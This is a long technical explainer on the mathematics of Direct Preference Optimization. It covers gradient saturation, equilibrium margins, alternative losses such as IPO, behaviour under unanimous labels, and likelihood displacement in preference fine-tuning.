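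In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. They describe β as a filter that removes well-separated pairs from training, and use this to explain some earlier results for β-DPO, a method that adapts β to the data. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 33% on pairs with a small reward gap and rose from 7% to 31% on pairs with a large gap. On their account, a small β lets closely matched pairs contribute about equally, while a large β concentrates training on misordered pairs and ignores those already far apart. One constant controls both effects, so they cannot be adjusted separately. The explanation transfers only partly to DPO, because SimPO has no reference model and its pairs start with different margins.

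The size of each training step also depends on the optimiser. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Multiplying all gradients by the same constant therefore has almost no effect on the step, so the β in front largely cancels, but the β inside the weight remains. For the same reason, saturation that affects all pairs equally shrinks the steps less than the table suggests. Saturation mainly changes how much each pair counts relative to the others.

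### Saturation and equilibrium

A margin can stop growing for a different reason: the labels disagree. Suppose a share p of labellers prefer y1 to y2, and let m be the margin of y1 over y2. Each label for y1 pushes the margin up with weight σ(−m). Each label for y2 pushes it down with weight σ(m). The net upward push is

pσ(−m) − (1 − p)σ(m) = p − σ(m),

which is zero when σ(m) = p, or equivalently when

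m = log(p/(1 − p)).

This is the equilibrium margin, and it is the same minimum that the derivation of the loss found.

When labels split 3 to 1, the margin m reaches equilibrium at log 3, or about 1.10. At that point each majority label has a gradient weight of 0.25 and each minority label a weight of 0.75. Three majority labels therefore cancel one minority label, and the margin stops changing even though every label still contributes to the gradient. At saturation, the margin barely changes because the contributions themselves are close to zero.

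At equilibrium, the odds of y1 against y2 equal the reference odds multiplied by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), as in the formula for the optimal policy.

| Share preferring y1 | Equilibrium margin | Weight of a majority label | Odds multiplied by, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 | 3 | 9 | 59,049 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.10 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |

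At β = 0.1, fitting a 3-to-1 vote for y1 over y2 multiplies the reference's odds of y1 against y2 by 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If the reference made y1 a thousand times less probable than y2, the trained policy would make it 59 times more probable. The gradient weight at this margin is still 0.25. Saturation therefore does little to keep a policy near its reference when β is small, because the policy can move very far before the sigmoid flattens.

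Disagreement among the labels can still correct an overconfident policy when the sigmoid is saturated. Suppose the margin overshoots to 5 on a pair whose labels split 3 to 1. Each majority label then has a weight of only 0.0067, while each minority label has a weight of 0.993. Averaged over the labels, the net push is 0.243 back towards equilibrium. If all labels agree, no finite equilibrium exists, and only saturation slows the margin's growth.

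How far the weights fall in practice depends heavily on the model and the data. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tracked the average of βσ(−m) on held-out pairs over the first 4,500 training examples. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it fell by 43.5% for Pythia-410M, 46.9% for Qwen-0.5B, 16.2% for Qwen1.5-7B and 3.7% for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, the falls ranged from 5.0% to 67.6%. The weight σ(−m) starts at 0.5, so even a fall of 67.6% leaves an average of 0.16, and the typical held-out pair was still some way from saturation. Pairs that the model had trained on may have been closer to it.

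### Training without the weight

With a constant weight, the loss on each pair would be −m, a straight line with no minimum. A policy could lower it without limit by making the rejected response less and less probable. The reference policy would also no longer affect the gradient, since it does so only through the weight.

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues reported that a language model degenerated when trained with unlikelihood, a baseline that raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x) without DPO's weight. When summarising Reddit posts, the model produced a few recognisable words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They attributed this to minimising the rejected response's likelihood without constraint, and left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless.

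The result supports limiting the gradient's push in some way, but not the sigmoid in particular. The baseline had its own adjustable coefficient on the rejected term, and Rafailov and colleagues did not report a run that differed from DPO only in the weight. Other losses also limit the push, some more strictly.

### Logistic, hinge and squared losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO as one member of a family of methods that differ in their loss. Predicting which of two responses people prefer is a binary classification problem, which has several long-established losses. DPO uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), which is −log σ(m) written out. SLiC, another method for learning from preference pairs, uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m). IPO uses the squared loss (m − 1)². Here is the push that each loss applies to the margin m, with negative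 numbers for a push downwards.

| Margin | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 1 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0 | −8 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0 | −18 |

As the margin grows, the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks gradually, while the gradient of the hinge loss drops to zero at a margin of 1. The squared loss pulls the margin back once it passes 1. It also has the largest gradient of the three on badly misordered pairs, so a mislabelled example could do more damage. The Savage loss σ(−m)², which Tang and colleagues also tested, is flat for both large positive and large negative margins, so badly misordered pairs have almost no effect on training. In classification it has proved robust to outliers.

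The hinge and squared losses limit how far margins grow, so they hold the policy closer to the reference at any given β. Tang and colleagues quantify this for small margins, where every smooth loss f behaves like a squared loss with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. For the logistic loss this ratio is 0.25/0.5, or one half. When the policy is near the reference, DPO therefore needs twice the β of IPO to keep it equally close.

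The losses also respond differently to disagreement among labellers. If 75% of labellers prefer one response, the logistic loss is minimised at a margin of 1.10, the hinge loss at 1 and the squared loss at 0.5. If 95% prefer it, the margins are 2.94, 1 and 0.9. The hinge loss's margin depends on which response the majority prefers but not on the size of the majority. Of the three, only the logistic loss reproduces the reward gaps of the Bradley–Terry model. The proof that DPO reaches the KL-regularised optimum for those rewards depends on this, so it no longer applies if another loss replaces the logistic loss to avoid saturation.

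### Non-saturating losses and the case for the weight

Several recent papers treat saturation as a defect. In *Orthogonalized Policy Optimization*, Wang argues that methods based on KL divergence stop learning too early because their gradients vanish as the policy becomes confident. Wang's alternative, OPO, penalises the squared deviation of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) from 1. Its gradient grows in proportion to the distance from a target, much like that of IPO's squared loss.

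Wang trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics with OPO and with GRPO, GSPO and DAPO, three reinforcement-learning methods that compare several sampled answers to the same question. Over the last 20 steps, the average reward was 0.756 for OPO, 0.713 for GSPO, 0.686 for GRPO and about 0.67 for DAPO. On 100 harder problems, after training on a tenth of the data, OPO and GSPO each solved 48%, while GRPO and DAPO each solved 44%. The follow-up method reached 47%, compared with the same 44%.

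These results provide little evidence about DPO's sigmoid, because DPO appears in Wang's first paper only in a plot of a two-response toy model, and none of the three rival methods has a log-sigmoid loss. Wang cites OPO's larger gradients as evidence that it avoids saturation, but gradient size did not track performance among the others, since GSPO had smaller gradients than GRPO and a higher reward. DPO's saturation comes from its sigmoid, which follows from the Bradley–Terry model of the labels, and not from KL divergence. An ordinary reward model therefore saturates in the same way, although its loss has no KL term. IPO keeps the log-ratios of the KL-penalised objective and does not saturate.

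Fan and colleagues work closer to DPO, replacing SimPO's log-sigmoid with the squared distance to a target margin. They also redefine the margin as a ratio between −1 and 1, which removes β, and they weaken the pull on pairs that have already passed the target. They set the target from the distribution of reward gaps before training, usually at the 90th percentile or above, so that most pairs keep contributing to the gradient. They report substantially better benchmark results than existing methods, but because they change both the reward and the loss, we can't attribute the gain to the lack of saturation alone.

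Mouiche and Bahi keep the log-sigmoid but delay its saturation. Their method multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as that response becomes improbable. This slows the growth of the margin, so the gradient keeps pushing up the chosen response's probability for longer. On Pythia-410M, the method cut the fall in the average coefficient from 43.5% to about 25%. The factor has a positive minimum, so the sigmoid still saturates eventually. The modified methods beat their baselines in all 32 comparisons judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, with win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%. But the comparisons used only 30 prompts, and a win rate measured once on each of 30 prompts has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Mouiche and Bahi also caution that slower saturation is not always better.

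A milder option is to shift the curve by subtracting a target μ from the margin inside the sigmoid. *APLOT* (2025) does this for reward models, so the weight becomes σ(μ − m). With μ = 3, a pair with a margin of 5 has a weight of 0.119 instead of 0.0067. SimPO includes a similar constant.

Other researchers have instead made the cut-off sharper. *RePO* (2025) replaces SimPO's log-sigmoid with a hinge, which gives full weight to pairs below a target margin and none to pairs above it. It proves that this weighting is the limit of SimPO's as β goes to infinity, and presents the cut-off as a useful way to filter data. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) kept the log-sigmoid but set the gradient to zero once a pair's loss fell below a threshold, and the result was consistently worse than DPO. The paper suggests that small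 models still need easy pairs to learn basic patterns. If that is right, the small weight that DPO leaves on learned pairs is useful.

Tang and colleagues compared loss shapes directly by training summarisation models with six losses, including the logistic, hinge and squared ones, over a wide range of β, and scoring them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The choice of β mattered more than whether the loss saturated. For every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were similar in height and came at similar KL divergences, although the squared losses did best at a β of about 1 and the others at about 10. In a second test, with a PaLM 2 model judging 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well.

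## Why unanimous labels leave the loss without a finite minimum

The DPO loss for a pair is lowest at a margin of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of labellers who prefer the chosen response. This margin is log 3 when three in four prefer it and infinite when they all do. With unanimous labels, the loss is −log σ(m), which falls towards zero as the margin m grows without reaching it, so the loss can still be reduced for any policy that gives the rejected response some probability. This applies to most preference datasets, because they contain a single label for each pair.

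### An infinite reward gap

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that unanimous labels can make the KL penalty ineffective. If people always prefer y1 to y2, the reward gap under Bradley–Terry must be infinite, because the sigmoid reaches 1 only at infinity. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of y2 against y1 by exp(−gap/β). When the gap is infinite, this factor is zero at any β, so the optimal policy never produces y2, even if the reference nearly always does.

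The KL penalty fails to stop the policy from always answering y1 because the penalty for doing so is finite. If the reference policy gives y1 a probability of 0.1, that penalty is 2.30β. No finite β makes it outweigh an infinite difference in reward.

The KL penalty is already weak when people are nearly unanimous. The reward gap is the log-odds of the preference, so it grows by 1 when the share preferring y1 goes from 50% to 73%, and again when it goes from 99% to 99.63%. Azar and colleagues doubt that the second increase should count as much as the first. At β = 0.1, a 99% preference multiplies the reference model's odds of y1 over y2 by 99¹⁰, or about 9 × 10¹⁹.

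### One label per pair

Small samples of people are often unanimous even when the wider population is not. If 80% of people prefer y1, three labellers will all agree 52% of the time and five will all agree 33% of the time. A single labeller always produces a unanimous sample, and one time in five that labeller will prefer the less popular response.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove what follows when no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set every response's probability freely. The DPO loss then approaches its lower bound only as the odds of each chosen response against its rejected partner, relative to the reference, go to infinity. This holds for every positive β. (It does not require the chosen responses to become more probable.)

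Statisticians knew the problem from sport, where a team that has won all its games gets an infinite estimated strength. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) restates Ford's 1957 result that finite estimates exist if and only if the teams cannot be split into two groups such that the first group won every game between them. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent condition on the graph that has an arrow from the winner of each game to the loser. The graph must be strongly connected, meaning that the arrows lead from any team to any other.

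When a pair of responses has only one label, the preferred response never loses to the other, so the estimated difference in their rewards is infinite. Ranking more responses doesn't fix this by itself. In a ranking of nine responses, the top one wins all eight of its comparisons, so the estimate for that prompt is still infinite.

In the toy case, suppose the dataset has one label for each of the three pairs of A, B and C, drawn with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The labels form a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, with probability 13%. Each response then has one win and one loss, so the fitted rewards are equal and the policy stays at the reference. Otherwise the labels form a ranking, and minimising the DPO loss drives all the probability to the top response. The top response is C in 64% of all possible datasets, B in 20% and A in 3%. With unlimited labels, the optimal policy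 at β = 1 would give A, B and C probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%.

### How fast the margin grows

Bradley–Terry estimation is a form of logistic regression, and machine-learning researchers call a dataset separable if some setting of the parameters gets every example right. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear models on such data, the gradient of the loss is not zero at any finite setting of the parameters. Moving the parameters in the direction of a separating solution increases every example's margin, so the examples' gradients cannot cancel. Under gradient descent with a fixed step size, the parameters grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, and the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

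The one-pair case can be solved exactly. The margin grows at a rate proportional to the pair's weight σ(−m). Choosing units of time that make the constant 1 gives

dm/dt = σ(−m), and therefore m + e^m = 1 + t

for a margin that starts at zero. Once m is large, e^m dominates the left-hand side and m is close to log t.

| Training time t | Margin m | Loss | Log-ratio difference at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
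| 10 | 2.18 | 0.107 | 22 nats |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.010 | 46 nats |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.0010 | 69 nats |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 92 nats |

Training for ten times as many steps adds about log 10, or 2.3, to the margin, so saturation greatly slows the drift but never stops it. If each response has its own adjustable score, the margin's growth rate is proportional to β², so reaching a given margin takes 100 times as many steps at β = 0.1 as at β = 1. Fisch and colleagues point out that β can limit how fast the policy approaches the degenerate solution but doesn't change that solution.

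For an ordinary classifier this growth is fairly harmless, because only the sign of its score decides the answer. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs. Between epoch 50 and the end, its loss on validation images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because it became overconfident about the images it got wrong, but its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. In DPO the size of the margin also matters, because it determines how often the language model produces each response.

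The logarithmic law also depends on the optimiser. Adam, widely used for language models, divides gradients by a running average of their size, as RMSprop does, and this undoes much of the slowing. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that the parameters at first grow in step with the sum of the step sizes. Growth becomes logarithmic only when the gradients are small compared with ε, a constant that Adam adds to the denominator. By then the parameters have reached a size of order log(1/ε), which is about 18 at PyTorch's default setting. The analysis covers linear models trained on the whole dataset at every step. In DPO each batch brings different pairs, and those not yet learned keep the running average up, so Adam probably undoes less of the slowing.

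### Does RLHF have the same problem?

RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels with the same loss, so with unanimous labels its best rewards are infinite too. The proof that DPO matches the two-stage pipeline on a given dataset assumes that the reward-model loss has a minimum. Azar and colleagues make the same assumption in their version, to exclude infinite rewards. The proof therefore does not cover unanimous labels, for which neither method has an optimum to compare.

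Azar and colleagues argue that the methods nevertheless differ in practice. Developers regularise reward models, which therefore underfit unanimous labels and give finite rewards that the KL penalty can counterbalance. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeat the argument in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*.

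The argument is good, but a finite reward gap can still have a large effect on the policy. A gap of 3 multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 20 at β = 1 and by about 10¹³ at β = 0.1. With a small β, even a well-regularised reward model can lead to a policy that almost never gives the rejected response.

DPO can underfit as well. Every policy is the KL-optimal policy for its own implicit reward, so stopping DPO at a margin of 3 gives the same odds as RLHF would give for a reward gap of 3. But RLHF lets a developer control the reward and the policy separately. The developer can stop training the reward model when its predictions on held-out pairs stop improving, then optimise the policy fully, at several values of β if necessary. In DPO a single run determines both, and stopping it early leaves some pairs underfitted when others are already overfitted.

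### What limits the drift in practice

Language models get much less training on each pair than the theory's limit requires. To demonstrate the problem, Azar and colleagues trained on three pairs for 18,000 steps with nine examples per step, so the policy saw each pair about 54,000 times. Fisch and colleagues trained a language model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ on 30,000 pairs for 10,000 steps with 16 examples per step, so it saw each pair about five times. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to curb the overfitting, but training has to stop quite early, because at β = 0.1 a margin of only 2.2 means a change of 22 nats.

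Shared parameters can also keep the margin finite. Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar pairs with one label each, and 80 of the labels favour the more polite response. A network that can't distinguish the pairs will treat them like 100 labels for one pair and settle at a margin of log 4, about 1.39. This lasts only until the network learns to distinguish them, which Fisch and colleagues expect is often possible because language models have billions of parameters and far fewer training pairs.

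*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses this early phase, in which the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Im and Li flip each label with probability ε. If the model's internal representation separates the two kinds of example well, the trained policy ranks almost all new pairs correctly even when ε is not far below one half, and with a larger dataset ε can be closer still. Poorly separated data need many more labels. The result covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, which suggests that early in training the choice among these losses matters less than the data. But the result concerns only which response gets the higher implicit reward, and a policy could rank every pair correctly while being much too far from its reference.

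### IPO

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. They define a family of objectives,

E[Ψ(p)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one drawn from the distribution that produced the data, and τ plays the role of β. If Ψ(p) is log(p/(1 − p)) and Bradley–Terry holds, the best policy is the one that RLHF and DPO aim for. This function goes to infinity as p approaches 1. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p instead, so it maximises the policy's average win rate minus the KL penalty. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so no preference can overwhelm the penalty completely.

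As with DPO, the objective reduces to a loss on labelled pairs. Writing h for the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))².

The squared loss (m − 1)² in the earlier comparison is IPO's loss up to a constant factor, with β = 2τ. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. DPO with β = 0.1 passes 5 nats at a margin of 0.5, when t in the table above would be only 1.15, and keeps increasing. If a pair has repeated labels and a share p of them favour one response, IPO's target for that pair becomes (2p − 1)/(2τ). For an 80% preference this is 3 nats at τ = 0.1, compared with 14 nats for DPO at β = 0.1.

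IPO policies can still be extreme, but unlike in DPO, τ controls how extreme they are. If the reference gives two responses equal probability and people always prefer one of them, the optimal IPO policy produces the preferred response 51% of the time at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1.

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on bandit problems, which have a handful of possible responses and no prompt. They used the training run of 18,000 steps described above and repeated it with ten random seeds. When the three labels formed a ranking, DPO converged to always giving the top response at every τ, while IPO kept a mixture when τ was large. DPO also drove the probability of a response that had never won to zero at every τ, whereas with IPO the reduction depended on τ. (The dataset printed for that experiment contains no comparison involving the response in question, in which case DPO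 would have left it alone. This is probably a misprint.)

A further experiment used four responses with known preference probabilities. y4 beat each of the others 75% of the time, while y1 beat y2 99% of the time but lost to y3 and y4 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y4 and DPO favoured y1, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the 99%. That explanation is doubtful, because a Bradley–Terry fit has to reproduce each response's expected number of wins. When all pairs are equally common, the response with the most wins therefore gets the highest reward, and y4 has 2.25 expected wins against 1.49 for y1. DPO's choice of y1 must come from the sampled labels or the training, not from the minimum of the loss with unlimited labels.

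IPO's fixed target also means that more evidence that one response is better than another can bring the two closer together, which Fisch and colleagues prove for rankings of any length. In the toy example, with equal reference probabilities and τ = 0.1, the labels C over B and B over A lead IPO to separate each pair by 5 nats, which puts C 10 nats above A. Adding a third label, C over A, reduces this gap to 6.7 nats, because that label also has a target of 5 nats.

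### Label smoothing, offsets and distillation

Other remedies change DPO less. The table shows where each loss has its minimum at β = 0.1 when a pair's labels are unanimous.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Log-ratio difference at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | no finite minimum |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | (h − 1/(2τ))² | 5 nats |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m) | 22 nats |
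| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) | no minimum, loss falls to −∞ |
| DPO with an offset Δ | −log σ(m − Δ) | no finite minimum |
| Distillation, reward gap of 1 | (m − 1)² | 10 nats |

Label smoothing treats every label as if a fraction ε of labellers had disagreed, so the loss is smallest when the margin m is log((1 − ε)/ε). *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) calls this version conservative DPO, credits it to Mitchell, and derives it from a model in which each label is flipped with probability ε. The exact likelihood under that model gives the loss −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], which still has no finite minimum, because the expression in brackets keeps rising with m. Label smoothing has a finite minimum because it replaces this loss with an upper bound.

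Robust DPO, as given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), changes the sign of the second term. On average, this removes the bias that random flips introduce, which is useful if the data contain flipped labels for the same or similar pairs, but it makes the drift worse on a pair with one label. At ε = 0.1 the push on the margin never falls below 0.125, so the margin grows in proportion to training time rather than to its logarithm.

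*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applies to DPO the kind of shift that *APLOT* uses for reward models, with a larger offset Δ when the chosen response is much better than the rejected one. Under the simple growth model, the margin is eventually close to log t + Δ, so a positive offset makes it larger. The method still often achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than DPO. In experiments that trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, the offset version produced between 66% and 100% of the best combinations of reward and KL, depending on dataset size. This suggests that using information about how much better one response is can help even if the loss has no finite minimum.

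Fisch and colleagues reintroduce the reward model but still avoid reinforcement learning. They train it on the preference pairs, score all the training responses once, and fit the policy's margins to the differences in score with a squared loss. These targets are finite because a trained network gives finite scores. If the scores are the true rewards and the data cover all responses, the policy that minimises this loss is also the optimum of the RLHF objective. The proof does not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

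Regularisation also matters when an attacker flips labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) bounds how far flipping a limited number of labels can move a log-linear policy, which is much simpler than a neural network. The bounds hold for any length of training only if the parameters stay within a limited region, where the loss keeps some curvature. Adding a regulariser increases the curvature but biases the policy.

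### Tests on language models

IPO's clear advantage in the bandit problems has not carried over to language models, as the comparison of losses by Tang and colleagues suggested. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) compiles results for Llama-3-8B in which IPO scores 24.8% and DPO 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, and IPO is slightly behind on three other benchmarks. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) found that IPO was one of the stronger baselines when training started from a Llama model.

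Fisch and colleagues compared the remedies on deliberately biased data. They relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries with a reward model that served as the true judge, then selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO. The best method was usually distillation from five reward models with different length biases. Adding a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) to DPO, which also gives the loss a finite minimum, did not improve on distillation. Since IPO has a finite minimum too, distillation's advantage probably came mainly from the reward models.

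On Anthropic's helpfulness data, without an added bias, the methods performed similarly. The five-model version beat the SFT model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. DPO and distillation from a single reward model each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons.

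## Why the probability of preferred responses can fall

In many DPO runs, the chosen response becomes less probable even as the margin grows and the loss falls, because the rejected response's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

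### A difference can grow while both terms fall

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so subtracting the same number from both leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose the toy dataset contains a single pair, in which C is preferred to B. Here are two policies that fit it equally well at β = 1.

| | A | B | C | Margin | Loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
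| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| First policy | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.71 | 0.065 | 1.10 |
| Second policy | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.71 | 0.065 | 0.11 |

Both policies make C five times as probable as B, and the loss depends only on that ratio. But the second policy halves C's probability and gives nearly all the probability to A, the worst response, which does not appear in the data.

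The DPO loss does not determine the probabilities of responses outside the dataset. This follows from the derivation of DPO, and Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove it in general form in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed experimentally that when the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, it moves to responses outside the dataset.

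This explains why displacement is possible. It does not explain why gradient descent would produce it, since every step pushes the chosen response up.

### When a training step lowers the chosen response

Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x). A small step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, so the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to

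g_w · (g_w − g_l) = ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l.

The first term directly raises the chosen response's log-probability, while the second is a side effect of lowering the rejected response's. The chosen response loses probability if g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖², which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and g_l to be longer. For example, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the chosen response's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one's by −3. The gap between them grows by 2, so the loss falls.

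If every response had its own adjustable score, training on a single pair could not lower the chosen response's probability. Each step would raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, so the chosen response's softmax probability would always rise. When training on a single pair does lower that probability, the fall therefore comes from parameters that the two responses share.

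Kim and colleagues' theory leaves out such sharing. It predicts that a response becomes more probable whenever its proportion of wins in the data exceeds the proportion that the policy predicts. The policy predicts 50% at the start of training, so a response that has won its only comparison should rise in probability. After one step on a single pair, the chosen response did rise, as did a response similar in meaning, while others barely changed. But after a step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen responses had fallen. Kim and colleagues attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses, which let an update for one affect another.

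*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured g_w · g_l for Llama-3-8B on pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and found it positive for 71.4% of them. Lowering the probability of the rejected response therefore usually pushes down the probability of the chosen one too, but the chosen response's probability falls overall only when g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖².

### An average that has to fall

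Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that a fall is what we should expect. If y is sampled from the reference, then

E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −KL(π_ref‖π),

which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. In the toy case, the optimal policy at β = 1 has log-ratios of −0.77 for A, 0.23 for B and 1.23 for C. Weighted by the reference probabilities, they average −0.27, even though two of the three responses have become more probable.

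Developers often run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses before DPO. If SFT succeeds, the chosen responses look like samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio has to fall too. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. The implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both declined when SFT came first, but those of the chosen responses stayed above zero without it.

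The identity is exact and applies to any method that changes the policy, so a modest fall in probability after SFT is not a sign that DPO has gone wrong. But it only weakly constrains any particular response. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a probability of 0.96 and training raises it to 0.99. The average log-ratio is still −0.026, because the alternatives lose a larger share of their probability. The identity therefore can't explain a large fall in the probability of a response that the reference already favoured. Razin and colleagues found such falls, and similar ones in base models that had not been through SFT.

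### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues studied the problem in its simplest form, where each prompt contained a statement and the model answered with a single token to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens for one epoch, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

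| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
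| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The probability of the preferred response fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. Earlier papers had attributed such falls to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between many training examples, but these falls occurred without any of those factors. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. It was benign when "Yes" lost probability to the same word with a space in front. It was catastrophic when training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely, because "Yes" is the opposite of the preferred answer.

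Their explanation is based on how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector and the hidden embedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the score of every other token whose vector points in that direction.

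A simplified model might place tokens on a single line from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference between them is +1, a step towards agreement. If the token vectors stay fixed, a unit step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but subtracting the vectors of two words with similar meanings still removes most of what they share, so the difference can point in a direction quite unrelated to either word.

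### Measuring similarity

For responses with many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This has the same form as the condition for a harmful step, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. A high score means the rejected response's embeddings overlap strongly with those of the chosen response, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The derivation treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter and sets some coefficients to one because they are mostly positive in practice, so the score is better for ranking pairs than for predicting how far the probability will fall.

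The score ranked pairs well by their effect on the probability of the chosen responses. Razin and colleagues scored every pair in UltraFeedback, took five groups of 512 pairs from the lowest to the highest scores, and trained a separate model with DPO on each. The probability of the chosen responses rose in the lowest-scoring groups; in the others it fell, and it fell further in groups with higher scores. The same pattern appeared when they used IPO instead of DPO, and on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings.

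The raw score is sensitive to length. In current models, the inner product of two hidden embeddings is nearly always positive (more than 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected response raises the score just by adding terms. Razin and colleagues corrected for length when they used the score to select data.

### The squeezing effect

A third explanation is that when training pushes down one output of a softmax, the probability of other outputs can fall too. In the toy case, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A gradient step that acts only to lower log π(C) reduces C's score and raises each of the other scores in proportion to its probability. With a step size of 1, the scores change by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9, and the new probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. A has gained more than C lost because B has also fallen.
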